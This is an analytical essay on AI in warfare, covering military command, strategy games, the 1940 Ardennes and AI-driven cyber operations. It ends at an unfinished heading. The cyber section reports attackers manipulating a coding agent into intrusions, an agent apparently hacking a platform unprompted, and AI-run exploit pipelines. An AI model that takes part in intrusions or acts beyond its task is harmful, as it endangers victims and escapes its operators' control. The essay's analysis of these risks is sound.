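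Jensen and Strohmeyer favour smaller staffs, which are compatible with either centralised or decentralised command. Twenty officers with AI could write detailed orders for every unit, or they could set broad aims and leave the rest to local commanders with their own AI.

Swarms make it even harder to distinguish centralised from decentralised command. Scharre expects them to require more decentralised command, because the drones would coordinate among themselves. But one officer might direct thousands of drones that once needed thousands of pilots, which would concentrate human control even as the drones made more of the decisions.

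Using the same AI model across units could remove one benefit of mission command. When captains interpret an order themselves, they make different mistakes, and some notice things that others miss. Units that share a model may all make the same mistake, and a decoy that fools one could fool them all. *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned in 2025 that commanders could become dependent on AI and amplify the biases in its training data. According to Defense One, the proposed remedy was to add deception to simulations, so that officers learn when to overrule the system.

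### A command for robots

RAND's analysts consider the change in organisation as difficult as the technology. Scharre gives the example of Britain, which pioneered the aircraft carrier but put its air force in charge of naval aviation, and had fallen behind Japan and the United States by the Second World War. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. When the gap is that small, much depends on how well each side uses its technology.

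The United States has started to reorganise. In its January AI strategy, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced projects to develop AI-powered swarms and software agents for battle management. In June, a Senate committee proposed a command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command is meant to bring drone operators and manufacturers together so they can change designs quickly, and to move spending decisions closer to frontline units.

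The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability and gives the command the task of "winning the cost exchange". The Pentagon wants Congress to establish the command by law, but the memo states that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

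These plans show that Pentagon leaders now accept much of the case for cheap mass, but they are not evidence that such a force would win. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. A useful precedent is Replicator, an earlier Pentagon programme that began in 2023 with the aim of quickly fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems but produced only hundreds.

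## How much a better strategist could gain

Somebody still has to tell a robot force or a fast targeting staff what to achieve. Planning means working out how to carry out an aim, such as landing 20,000 troops on an island by Thursday. Strategy means choosing which aims to pursue and which risks and losses to accept for them.

The two overlap in practice. Planners who protect the landing by bombing the enemy's early-warning radars accept a risk of nuclear escalation, even if they never discuss it. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith argues that AI can shape how leaders understand their purposes, as well as the means they have for pursuing them.

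The gains measured so far are in planning, as in the DASH experiments. A machine that is also a better strategist than any general or president is still hypothetical, and Weisiger argues that even such a machine would gain less than people expect.

### Weisiger's case for modest gains

Weisiger assumes that AGI would be smarter and faster than people and asks what could still stop it. One obstacle is that capable enemies avoid being predictable. They can deliberately choose between options at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A poker player who bluffs at random with one weak hand in five gives opponents no pattern to exploit, and neither does a general who sets attack times by rolling dice. Even a perfect intelligence would lose a good share of the time against such an enemy. It might also lose in ways that no human would, since current AI systems solve hard problems but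 fail at some basic ones, and an enemy would look for those failures.

Good defences would remain hard to break. Modern armies scatter into cover, combine different weapons and give up ground to gain time, because any force that gathers in one place risks being destroyed. An AGI that could simulate all this might find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

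A new weapon or method would also lose much of its advantage once the enemy adapted, as happened with drones in Ukraine. Weisiger adds that ordinary AI will provide many of the benefits of speed well before AGI exists. The first country with AGI might therefore crush an army that had no AI, yet gain much less against an advanced one.

Finally, victory on the battlefield may not bring the political result the victor wants. Weisiger doubts that even a message skillfully worded by an AGI could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected that an AGI had written the occupier's appeals might resist harder.

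If this is right, the first country with a military AGI would have a real but limited lead, and its rivals would have little reason to attack it before it had one. Weisiger considers cyber operations the most likely exception, although air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, would limit AGI there too.

The premises are not equally strong. The political premise is supported by a long record of past wars, including Afghanistan and Iraq. The premise about countermeasures assumes that the enemy survives long enough to find them, which a country that collapses in six weeks may not. The premise about unpredictability is the most precise, and a small game shows how far it applies.

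### A game with two routes

Suppose an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. The attacker succeeds 80% of the time on the unblocked road and 20% of the time on the blocked one.

If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker's chance of success is (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 50%, whichever road it takes. A smarter attacker cannot improve on that, because coin tosses have no pattern to find. If the defender has habits that let the attacker predict its choice correctly 70% of the time, the chance rises to (0.7 × 80%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 62%.

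| Situation | How often the attacker finds the open road | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The defender tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| The attacker predicts the defender fairly well | 70% | 62% |
| The attacker predicts the defender perfectly | 100% | 80% |
| The defender predicts the attacker fairly well | 30% | 38% |

Attackers have habits too, so better prediction can also help the defence. An attacker who suspects this can choose by tossing a coin and get back to 50%.

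The value of prediction depends on how much more likely an attack is to succeed on the open road than on the other. Here the gap is 60 percentage points, so being right 70% of the time instead of 50% raises the attacker's chance of success by a fifth of that, or 12 points. If the defender had fortified both roads, so that the attacker succeeded 30% of the time on the less defended one and 20% on the other, the same skill would add only 2 points. Weisiger's point about prepared defences therefore strengthens the point about unpredictability.

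A twelve-point advantage can still matter a great deal over a campaign. If the attacker has to win three of five such battles, a 62% chance of winning each one raises its chance of winning the campaign from 50% to about 72%. If the defender notices after two battles that the enemy keeps guessing right, and starts choosing by coin toss, the attacker's chance, measured from the start, is about 59%.

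In this game, a better strategist has no advantage over a defender who chooses at random, keeps the choice hidden and faces only these two roads. Real defenders rarely meet all three conditions. If one road leads to the capital, the defender may be unwilling to leave its defense to chance. The attacker may also find a third road the defender never considered, or a weapon that improves the odds on both.

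AI's ability to predict a particular enemy is much less certain. ChatGPT played Russia unconvincingly in Wolfe's wargame, and Gemini failed to predict GPT-5.2's nuclear campaign in Payne's tournament.

### The Ardennes in 1940

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is hard to explain for anyone who doubts the value of clever strategy. The two sides were roughly equal in strength apart from Germany's larger air force, yet Germany won in six weeks. Weisiger uses the campaign to argue that even a brilliant plan is a gamble against an equally strong opponent.

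The first German plans put the main attack in the north, through Belgium and the Netherlands. Hitler rejected them as too predictable, according to *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023). The revised plan sent the main force through the Ardennes, a rugged region further south. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, had assigned few forces there. He had drawn up three versions of a plan to rush his best troops into Belgium. The final version also committed the Seventh Army, previously held largely in reserve near Reims, to the far north.

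In terms of the game, Gamelin always guarded the northern road. He did so because fighting in Belgium would keep the war away from France's northern industry and add Belgian divisions to his own, and because the British wanted to keep German aircraft and submarines away from the coast. Choosing a road by coin toss would have meant ignoring these interests.

Colonel Ulrich Liss, a German specialist on the Allies, played their side in the German war games and correctly judged how they would react, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* discussion of Ernest May's history *Strange Victory*. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion sooner, but it could hardly have predicted the Allies much better.

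The attack was risky even with accurate prediction. In *Success of the German Army*, the historian Geoffrey Wawro describes seven armoured divisions racing for the coast with an exposed flank 300 kilometres long and no infantry behind them. In *Germans invade the Low Countries*, the historian Adam Tooze calls the operation "phenomenally high risk". If the Allies had recognised the main attack sooner and turned their forces towards it, they might have encircled the German army.

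This supports Weisiger's claim that AGI could find the best gamble without removing the risk. But the best gamble may be far better than the alternatives. In the game, perfect prediction raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, which most generals would consider a huge improvement. Nobody can tell from a single success which figure was closer to the real odds in 1940.

A better strategist might have helped France even more. Shuster blames the Allies for planning against only one German course of action, and a good adviser could have pointed out this mistake. If the defender in the game kept a central reserve that held the attacker to a 40% chance on either road, the attacker would gain nothing by predicting the defender's choice, and the defender would do better than by tossing a coin. Gamelin gave up most of that protection when he sent the Seventh Army north.

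Speed mattered at least as much as foresight. In May's account, as America's *Strange Victory* summarises it, French generals had convincing evidence of the main attack in the Ardennes but reacted too slowly, and lost the war in four days. A side that can see the enemy's choice and respond in time doesn't need to predict it. If the attacker sees which road the defender has taken, it succeeds 80% of the time, even if the defender chose by coin toss. If the defender sees the attack coming and can move in time, the attacker's chance falls to 20%. Each changes the attacker's chance by 30 points, compared with 12 for an attacker who predicts correctly 70% of the time. AI that shortened the time between seeing and responding could therefore matter more than AI that predicted well, though it could help either side.

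Britain fought on after Germany's victory in France, and by 1945 the Allies had occupied Germany. Franz Halder, the German chief of staff, had accepted the gamble because he saw no way to win a slow war of attrition in France, according to History Hit's *How a Couple of Weeks of German Brilliance in 1940*. The plan was excellent, but it served a disastrous strategy that a better planner would not have fixed.

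### Strategy at machine speed

Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines governments that take strategic guidance from AI models, which mostly play against other governments' models. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini various scenarios, had them react to one another's moves and then discussed the lessons with them. The results suggested that such models would trade dozens of moves a day in search of an advantage. Even models that identified the risk of escalation could end up exchanging moves that escalated towards conflict. Leaders might be afraid to take back control, because the other side's model would keep making moves while they deliberated.

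Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from a small number of scenarios and a few models. The format may also explain some of the pace, because a model usually supplies a move when asked. Physical moves take time, however quickly a computer orders them. A ship at 20 knots needs about three days to get from Guam to Taiwan, so most of the dozens of daily moves would have to be messages, sanctions, cyber operations or orders to forces already in place. Those are enough to start a war, and the models in Payne's tournament never made a concession.

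Mazarr and Weisiger disagree less than they seem to. Weisiger doubts that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive lead, but the danger Mazarr describes could arise without one. Two evenly matched AI systems could draw their governments into a war that neither government chose. AI would then have changed how states use force without giving either side an advantage.

Contributors to the book that contains Mazarr's chapter disagree about the lead. Hal Brands, its editor, treats American advantage as the foundation of stability in an age of AGI, according to a review by Alnajar. Mark Leonard expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase any first-mover advantage. If Leonard is right, even the modest lead that Weisiger allows would not last.

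A stronger challenge to Weisiger comes from China. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng are scholars at China's National Defense University, which trains the country's most senior commanders, and Hu designed the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Their essay *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily* in January 2025, rejects the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons. They expect its greatest effects to come from faster scientific and technical progress, and they predict autonomous weapons that are strong in attack and hard to defend against.

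In the two-route game, such a strategist would not need to predict anything. If new weapons raised the attacker's chance to 95% on the open road and 60% on the guarded one, it would succeed about 78% of the time against a defender who chose which road to guard by coin toss. Weisiger would reply that the enemy will find a countermeasure, and for most weapons it probably will. The reply is weaker if one side's AGI can invent the next weapon before the other side has countered the last one. Nobody knows whether it could, because factories would still have to build each weapon.

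Rong and Hu also expect AGI to reduce miscalculation in decisions to go to war, but they worry that it could make leaders overconfident and tempt them into "desperate gambles". If a government will attack only with at least a 60% chance of success, raising its chances from 50% to 62% could lead it to start a war, even though an advantage that small would not decide most battles. The danger is greater if both governments have such systems and each forecasts a 62% chance of victory for itself, since at least one of them must be wrong.

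Rong and Hu are less convincing when they claim that AGI will favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence. They give no evidence, and the fighting in Ukraine suggests that cheap drones and constant surveillance have made large attacks on land harder. The essay is not a guide to Chinese policy either. Its English translator found no visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing has since turned to practical matters such as procurement. Rong and Hu themselves doubt that AGI could grasp the practical side of war and want people to keep control of it.

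### Whether judgement stays human

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect better machines to make people more important in war. They define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, and judgement as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They argue that as machines make predictions easier to get, demand grows for people who can decide what to do about them, just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper.

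In a hypothetical choice between two plans, the cautious one offers a 30% chance of victory, a 60% chance of stalemate and a 10% chance of ruin. The bold one offers a 55% chance of victory and a 45% chance of ruin. If victory is worth 100, ruin 0 and stalemate 50, the cautious plan scores 60 and the bold plan 55. If stalemate is worth only 25, the cautious plan's score falls to 45, below the bold plan's 55. A machine could forecast every probability perfectly and still be unable to recommend a plan until someone had decided how bad a stalemate would be.

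Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Strategy lacks both, because great-power wars are too rare to give a machine or a general many examples to learn from, and governments often disagree internally about what they want. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that war may not supply the good data and clear judgement AI depends on.

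The economic argument holds only while judgement is scarce. If the same system supplied both prediction and judgement, demand for human judgement could fall. Later results have already weakened some older doubts about AI. In Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, which predates today's language models, the engineer Missy Cummings expected AI to be extremely unreliable in uncertain settings, especially in situations it had never encountered. The best tool in DASH-3 later beat human planners at unfamiliar problems, although its makers had prepared the data for it.

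Recent evidence on open-ended work is less favourable to AI. METR found models much weaker at tasks that depend on judgement than at software, and the models that Jensen and colleagues questioned about escalation often changed their answers from one run to the next. An adviser whose preferences shift like that lacks what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement, a stable view of what the outcomes are worth.

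Models will probably get better at judgement in unfamiliar situations, since it is a skill that better training may produce. Deciding what a country should be willing to lose also requires authority, which a model does not gain by being right more often. But leaders could keep that authority and still hand over most of the thinking. A model might predict what a president would want after a week's reflection and present that as the national interest. If the president simply agreed, he or she would contribute little beyond formal approval. An essay published by CSIS predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will blur, and Mazarr cites evidence that "cognitive surrender" already occurs when people can let a model do difficult thinking for them.

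A very capable system could make this harder to resist. An article in Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders may one day carry out machine-made strategies that are valid but incomprehensible. A commander who could not follow the reasoning would struggle to tell a brilliant plan from one that overlooked something important. In 1940, the German generals who distrusted the Ardennes plan could at least argue with the people who had written it.

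Enemies would have reason to target human judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an opponent who faces good predictions to change the problem, for example by spreading disinformation or dividing an alliance, and they think wars could become longer and less decisive as a result. Even if an alliance had the best strategic AI, its members would still need to agree on what to ask of it.

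## What AI can now do in cyber attack and defence

Cyber operations are the most likely exception to Weisiger's argument for modest gains, and AI's progress is easier to measure there than in strategy. The evidence comes from tests on practice networks and from real break-ins, though nearly all the break-ins were peacetime espionage or crime.

### The stages of an intrusion

AI agents can already do much of the reconnaissance for a cyber attack. A hacking team that wants to stop the cranes at an enemy port, for example, starts by finding out which computers the port uses and which suppliers connect to them. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes agents that map which organisations trust each other's systems and then break in through a weakly protected supplier. The agents also look for systems that get little attention, such as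 employee apps and old services.

The team then needs a flaw in the port's software, either a known one that the port has not repaired or a zero-day vulnerability, which is unknown to those who could repair it. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500.

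Gaining entry often requires an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, wrote an exploit that combined four flaws to break out of a web browser and gain greater control of the computer running the browser. Anthropic said this would have taken experts weeks. Intruders can also get in with stolen or guessed passwords, which AI agents search for too.

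The first computer the team enters is unlikely to be the one that runs the cranes, so the team has to move through the network and take over more powerful accounts. The FBI found that some AI-driven intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Finally, the team copies files, deletes them or stops the cranes. The main AI-assisted campaigns on record have stolen information, and published accounts of them describe no physical damage. In early 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months.

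### From Claude Code to Mythos

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming agent, into attacking roughly 30 organisations around the world. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) dates the discovery to September. According to IAPS, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though that figure doesn't measure how difficult the work was. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that the hackers used fairly simple tools and got into only a handful of their targets.

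On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally, because of its hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, had Mythos carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and completed 22 in its best run. In long operations, earlier models had lost track and repeated approaches that had already failed.

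Recovering from failure matters greatly in a long attack. A hypothetical agent with an 80% chance of completing each step has less than a 0.1% chance of completing all 32 without a failure. If it can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, its chance of completing each step rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing the attack rises to about 27%. Retries use more computing power, and the institute found that models performed better with more of it. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

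The institute concluded that Mythos could by itself attack small company networks with weak security. Such networks are much easier to attack than well-defended military ones. Mythos and the other models also failed to complete a second simulation, which imitated the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, power lines and refrigeration (operational technology).

The April scores are probably a lower bound on what the best models could do by December. IAPS cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, and Anthropic now offers vetted security teams a later version, Mythos 5.1.

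### Vapor Panda and the Artex tool

Artex turns an ordinary language model into a hacking system. The user describes a goal in words, and AI agents convert it into commands and carry them out. A Chinese engineer released the tool in August 2026 for defensive testing, and hackers adapted it for attacks. The engineer removed the public code in October, but copies still circulate.

Artex has no model of its own, so attackers can connect almost any model to it. The FBI found that they mostly use Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which are fairly cheap and have few visible safeguards. Artex would therefore still work if American companies blocked every Chinese user from their models during a war.

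A Chinese state-backed group has used the AI tool ARTEX for espionage, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), which calls the group Vapor Panda. The campaign began on 17 October. In 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, a European prime minister's office, telecom companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear technology.

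CrowdStrike estimates that the Chinese hackers using ARTEX, an AI-powered tool, broke into about 140 of the more than 200 organisations they targeted. This figure combines confirmed break-ins with others in which the company had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity after the break-in at only nine organisations. The campaign is therefore much better evidence that AI can break into many organisations quickly than that it can exploit the access it gains.

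The gain in speed is easier to establish. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that hackers working by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could issue more than 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, because agents often try things that fail.

A human operator still set the campaign's objectives and stepped in to help the agents get past defences. Some victims had also made the intrusions easier. In one, the operator gave an agent a set of keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. Meyers said only the speed and scale of the attacks were new.

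On 4 December, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably also used Artex against several American government agencies. The targets included sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). China denies such accusations. Constantin (2026) notes in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that the importance of the breaches is unclear. Artex typically exploits known flaws that the victim has not fixed. Joe Lin, the head of an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that attackers give up some stealth and depth for this speed. That loss matters much more to an intruder who has to stay hidden until a war begins than to one stealing files.

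### The attack without a human operator

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes what Google believes was the first cyber attack that AI ran from beginning to end. The hackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, which are presumably easier to break into than a defence ministry's systems. They left comments in Russian in their code, but Google did not name a group or a state.

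Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes how the hackers' system monitored widely used software for patches, compared the code before and after each patch to find the flaw it fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. This approach relies on victims being slow to install patches.

"Fully automated" here means that people did not carry out the attack themselves, though they still built the system and gave it a purpose. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had already hacked Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, without an attacker guiding it, though it did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. A military that used such agents would have to worry that they might also break into systems it had not meant to attack.

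Many AI-written exploits still don't work. In May, Google reported a criminal group's exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, the first it believed criminals had built with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably kept it from succeeding. The makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

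Attackers are exploiting more previously unknown software flaws, or zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. AI is a plausible cause, but the count does not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

### Attack plans for power and water systems

The security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks on operational technology, such as the software that monitors water treatment. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific goal. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

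*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36% of attempts and the best American one in 5%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones were unable to plan an attack or refused to.

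A physical attack requires more than a plan. The models received information that a real attacker would have to steal, and the stolen information might be wrong, since a plant may have replaced a controller without updating its diagrams. Equipment can also have protection that no computer controls, such as a valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. Staff may notice that something is wrong and run the pumps by hand.

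Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of reaching the plant's control network, a 50% chance that its information is accurate and a 20% chance of getting past the safety equipment and the staff. If its AI model writes a sound plan 5% of the time, the attack has a 0.15% chance of success. Raising that 5% to 90% makes the chance of success 2.7%, which is 18 times as high. More than 97% of attacks would still fail, but an attacker that could try 100 similar plants with the better model would expect to succeed at two or three of them.

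AI may improve the other odds too. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that AI could map a network quietly and without tiring once inside. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and Thomas expects that better supporting software would have raised the scores. Even failed attempts can disrupt sensitive industrial equipment by sending it unexpected commands. But unplanned disruption is hard to aim, so it makes a poor military tool.

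### Finding flaws first

Defenders can use the same abilities to search their own software. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, had survived for 16 years although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. Developers have since repaired both. Many of the others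 had not yet been repaired, and Anthropic was withholding their details until they were.

Searching first gives defenders a more lasting advantage when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and its makers use AI to find and repair 80. If the attacker's AI has an 80% chance of finding each flaw, regardless of whether the makers found it, it will find about 16 of the remaining 20, and one may be enough for a successful attack. If the attacker uses a similar model that overlooks the same 20, it may find none.

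If different AI systems find the same flaws, that would also hurt intelligence agencies that stockpile zero-days for a crisis, because a defender's AI could find and remove them first. IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose value if many countries can find the same ones. It adds that a state with enough computing power might then search the particular software a target uses for a new flaw whenever it needed one.

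The defenders' head start may be short. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. According to Just Security, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

IAPS found no sign that Glasswing initially included the big manufacturers of operational technology, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose absence would matter in a war. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest cyber models to a wider group of vetted security professionals, in three tiers of access. AI can also help organisations that write no software, by running test attacks on their networks and showing them what to fix. Such tests used to be too expensive for many hospitals and utilities.

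### The delay between a patch and a repair

Finding a flaw in software doesn't protect its users until the flaw is fixed. The software's maker has to write a patch, which is new code that removes the flaw, and every user then has to install it. According to Just Security, the usual lag between release and installation is weeks to months.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they are getting faster at using that information. IAPS cites a count in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to an exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The count may exaggerate the fall, because if it groups flaws by year of disclosure, it cannot yet include 2026 flaws that are first exploited in 2028. But CrowdStrike found a similar pattern in attacks it observed in the first half of 2026. ASIS International reports that, for flaws with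 a published demonstration exploit, 88% of the exploitation came within 48 hours of disclosure.

The table shows how long, on average, a system would stay open to attack if its operator installed patches at fixed intervals and each new patch came out at a random point within an interval. It assumes that every exploit takes the average time to appear.

| Time until an exploit appears | Patches installed weekly | Patches installed every 30 days | Patches installed every 90 days |
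|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years (2018) | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 23 days (2025) | 0 days | 0.8 days | 25 days |
| 20 hours (April 2026) | 2.7 days | 14 days | 44 days |

Attackers have little left to gain from writing exploits faster. An operator that patches every 90 days is exposed for 44 days on average, and would be exposed for only one more day even if AI could write an exploit the instant a patch appeared. Switching to weekly patching would cut its current exposure to less than 3 days.

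Operators of physical equipment find it especially hard to keep their software patched. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations, cited by IAPS, only 15% patched their operational technology at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared interrupting operations. Some older equipment no longer receives patches. Warships and air-defence batteries would presumably face the same problem in a war, when shutting them down for an update would be most dangerous.

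This delay complicates the case for Glasswing. Thousands of discoveries mean thousands of patches, and an automated system like the one Google described can search each patch for clues to the flaw it fixes. Organisations that patch quickly become safer, but those that patch slowly may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. Attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered flaws, which limits the danger, but AI could raise that share by making exploits easier to write.

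Some repairs may take much longer than installing a patch. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. If a widely used method of encryption failed, armed forces would have to replace it in every radio, satellite link and computer that used it.

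### Software with a proof

Testing can miss flaws, as it did in FFmpeg, where five million runs of the faulty line never included the input that triggered the problem. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input.

To prove that software is safe, an engineer states a property precisely, for example that no incoming message can make a program write outside its own part of the computer's memory. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a small program checks each step.

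The proof is usually the laborious part. Australian researchers needed years of expert work to complete one in 2009 for seL4, the core of a small operating system. Language models suit the task because the checker rejects false proofs, and the model can try again until it finds a valid one. People still have to make sure that the stated property is the one they need.

Proofs would remove some of the flaws that attackers look for, which is better than racing to patch them. But a proof covers only the stated property, and it relies on assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the system. It would not have stopped the Vapor Panda intrusion that used old keys, because the software would have accepted them as designed. It also doesn't help an old power station until someone replaces its software.

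### Detecting a fast attacker

When an intruder gets in, defenders have to notice and respond before it reaches anything important. Fast AI tools make noticing easier because they try so many things that they set off alarms. Amazon executives say in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that attackers can blend in, although the tools leave recognisable traces.

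Responding in time is harder. If an intruder needs less than three hours to gain privileged access, an alert that nobody reads until the next morning comes too late to prevent it. The number of alerts is also growing, and CrowdStrike (2026) reports that those set off by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. Defenders therefore use AI to pick out the few alerts that need a person's attention.

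Some security experts think established methods can contain most of the danger. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson 2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objects that the chief executive did not explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police. Most known AI attacks so far have used old flaws and weak passwords, which supports Martin's caution. However, the police would be less of an obstacle to a state at war.

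The record is also biased, because it contains only attacks that somebody detected. If AI agents can also work slowly and quietly, the quiet ones are the least likely to appear in a security company's report. Artex was noisy, but that may be typical only of the AI attackers that defenders catch.

To keep up with fast attacks, defenders can let software disconnect a suspicious computer without waiting for a person to approve it. A false alarm in an office might make somebody lose an hour's work, but in an air-defence network during a missile attack it could switch off a working radar. An enemy who knew this could try to trigger the alarm on purpose.

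## Whether cyber attacks could decide a major war

A computer break-in matters to a war only if it changes the fighting or a government's decisions. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many analysts expected a large cyber campaign, which some predicted would accompany an invasion and others predicted would replace one. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*, found that Russia's cyber attacks fell far short of both predictions. Russia had skilled hackers and months to prepare, so greater speed would not obviously have changed the result.

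### What Russian hackers did in Ukraine

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The United States and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack was well timed, but Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate.

A more ambitious attack failed. In February, Sandworm, a group that analysts link to Russian military intelligence, infected the network of a Ukrainian energy company, but it did not try to cut the power until April, and defenders discovered the attack before it took effect. According to GZERO Media's *Why hasn’t Ukraine suffered a debilitating Russian cyberattack?*, the power cut would have affected 2 million people, more than any earlier one caused by hackers. Russia may have waited because it expected a quick victory and wanted to capture the power grid intact.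 Ukraine had strengthened its defences after years of Russian attacks, and the delay gave it two more months to find the intruders.

Kostyuk and Gartzke offer a more general explanation. Cyber operations mostly gather and spread information, while armies take territory, so the two overlap less than analysts had assumed. In an April 2022 article in Defense One, they wrote that Russia had not made cyber operations an integral part of its campaign. They expected hacking to stay secondary, although stolen intelligence could still help an army.

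Later assessments disagree about how much the attacks achieved. CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) notes that some experts called the conflict the "world's first full-scale cyberwar" while others said the attacks had "fallen flat". CNA attributes part of the disagreement to very high early expectations. Both descriptions can be true, because Russia could launch a record number of attacks without any of them moving the front line.

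Ukraine may also have been an unusually hard target. The Baker Institute's *Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* points out that the country at first fought with older weapons that had few network connections, so hackers had less to attack. American forces depend far more on software and data links.

In the war against Iran, the United States and Israel had AI and strong cyber forces but used hacking mainly to support air strikes. According to ICT's *Operational Integration of AI and Cyber*, their cyber units targeted Iran's air-defence systems as part of the strike campaign rather than fighting a separate cyber war.

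### Sulmeyer's three limits

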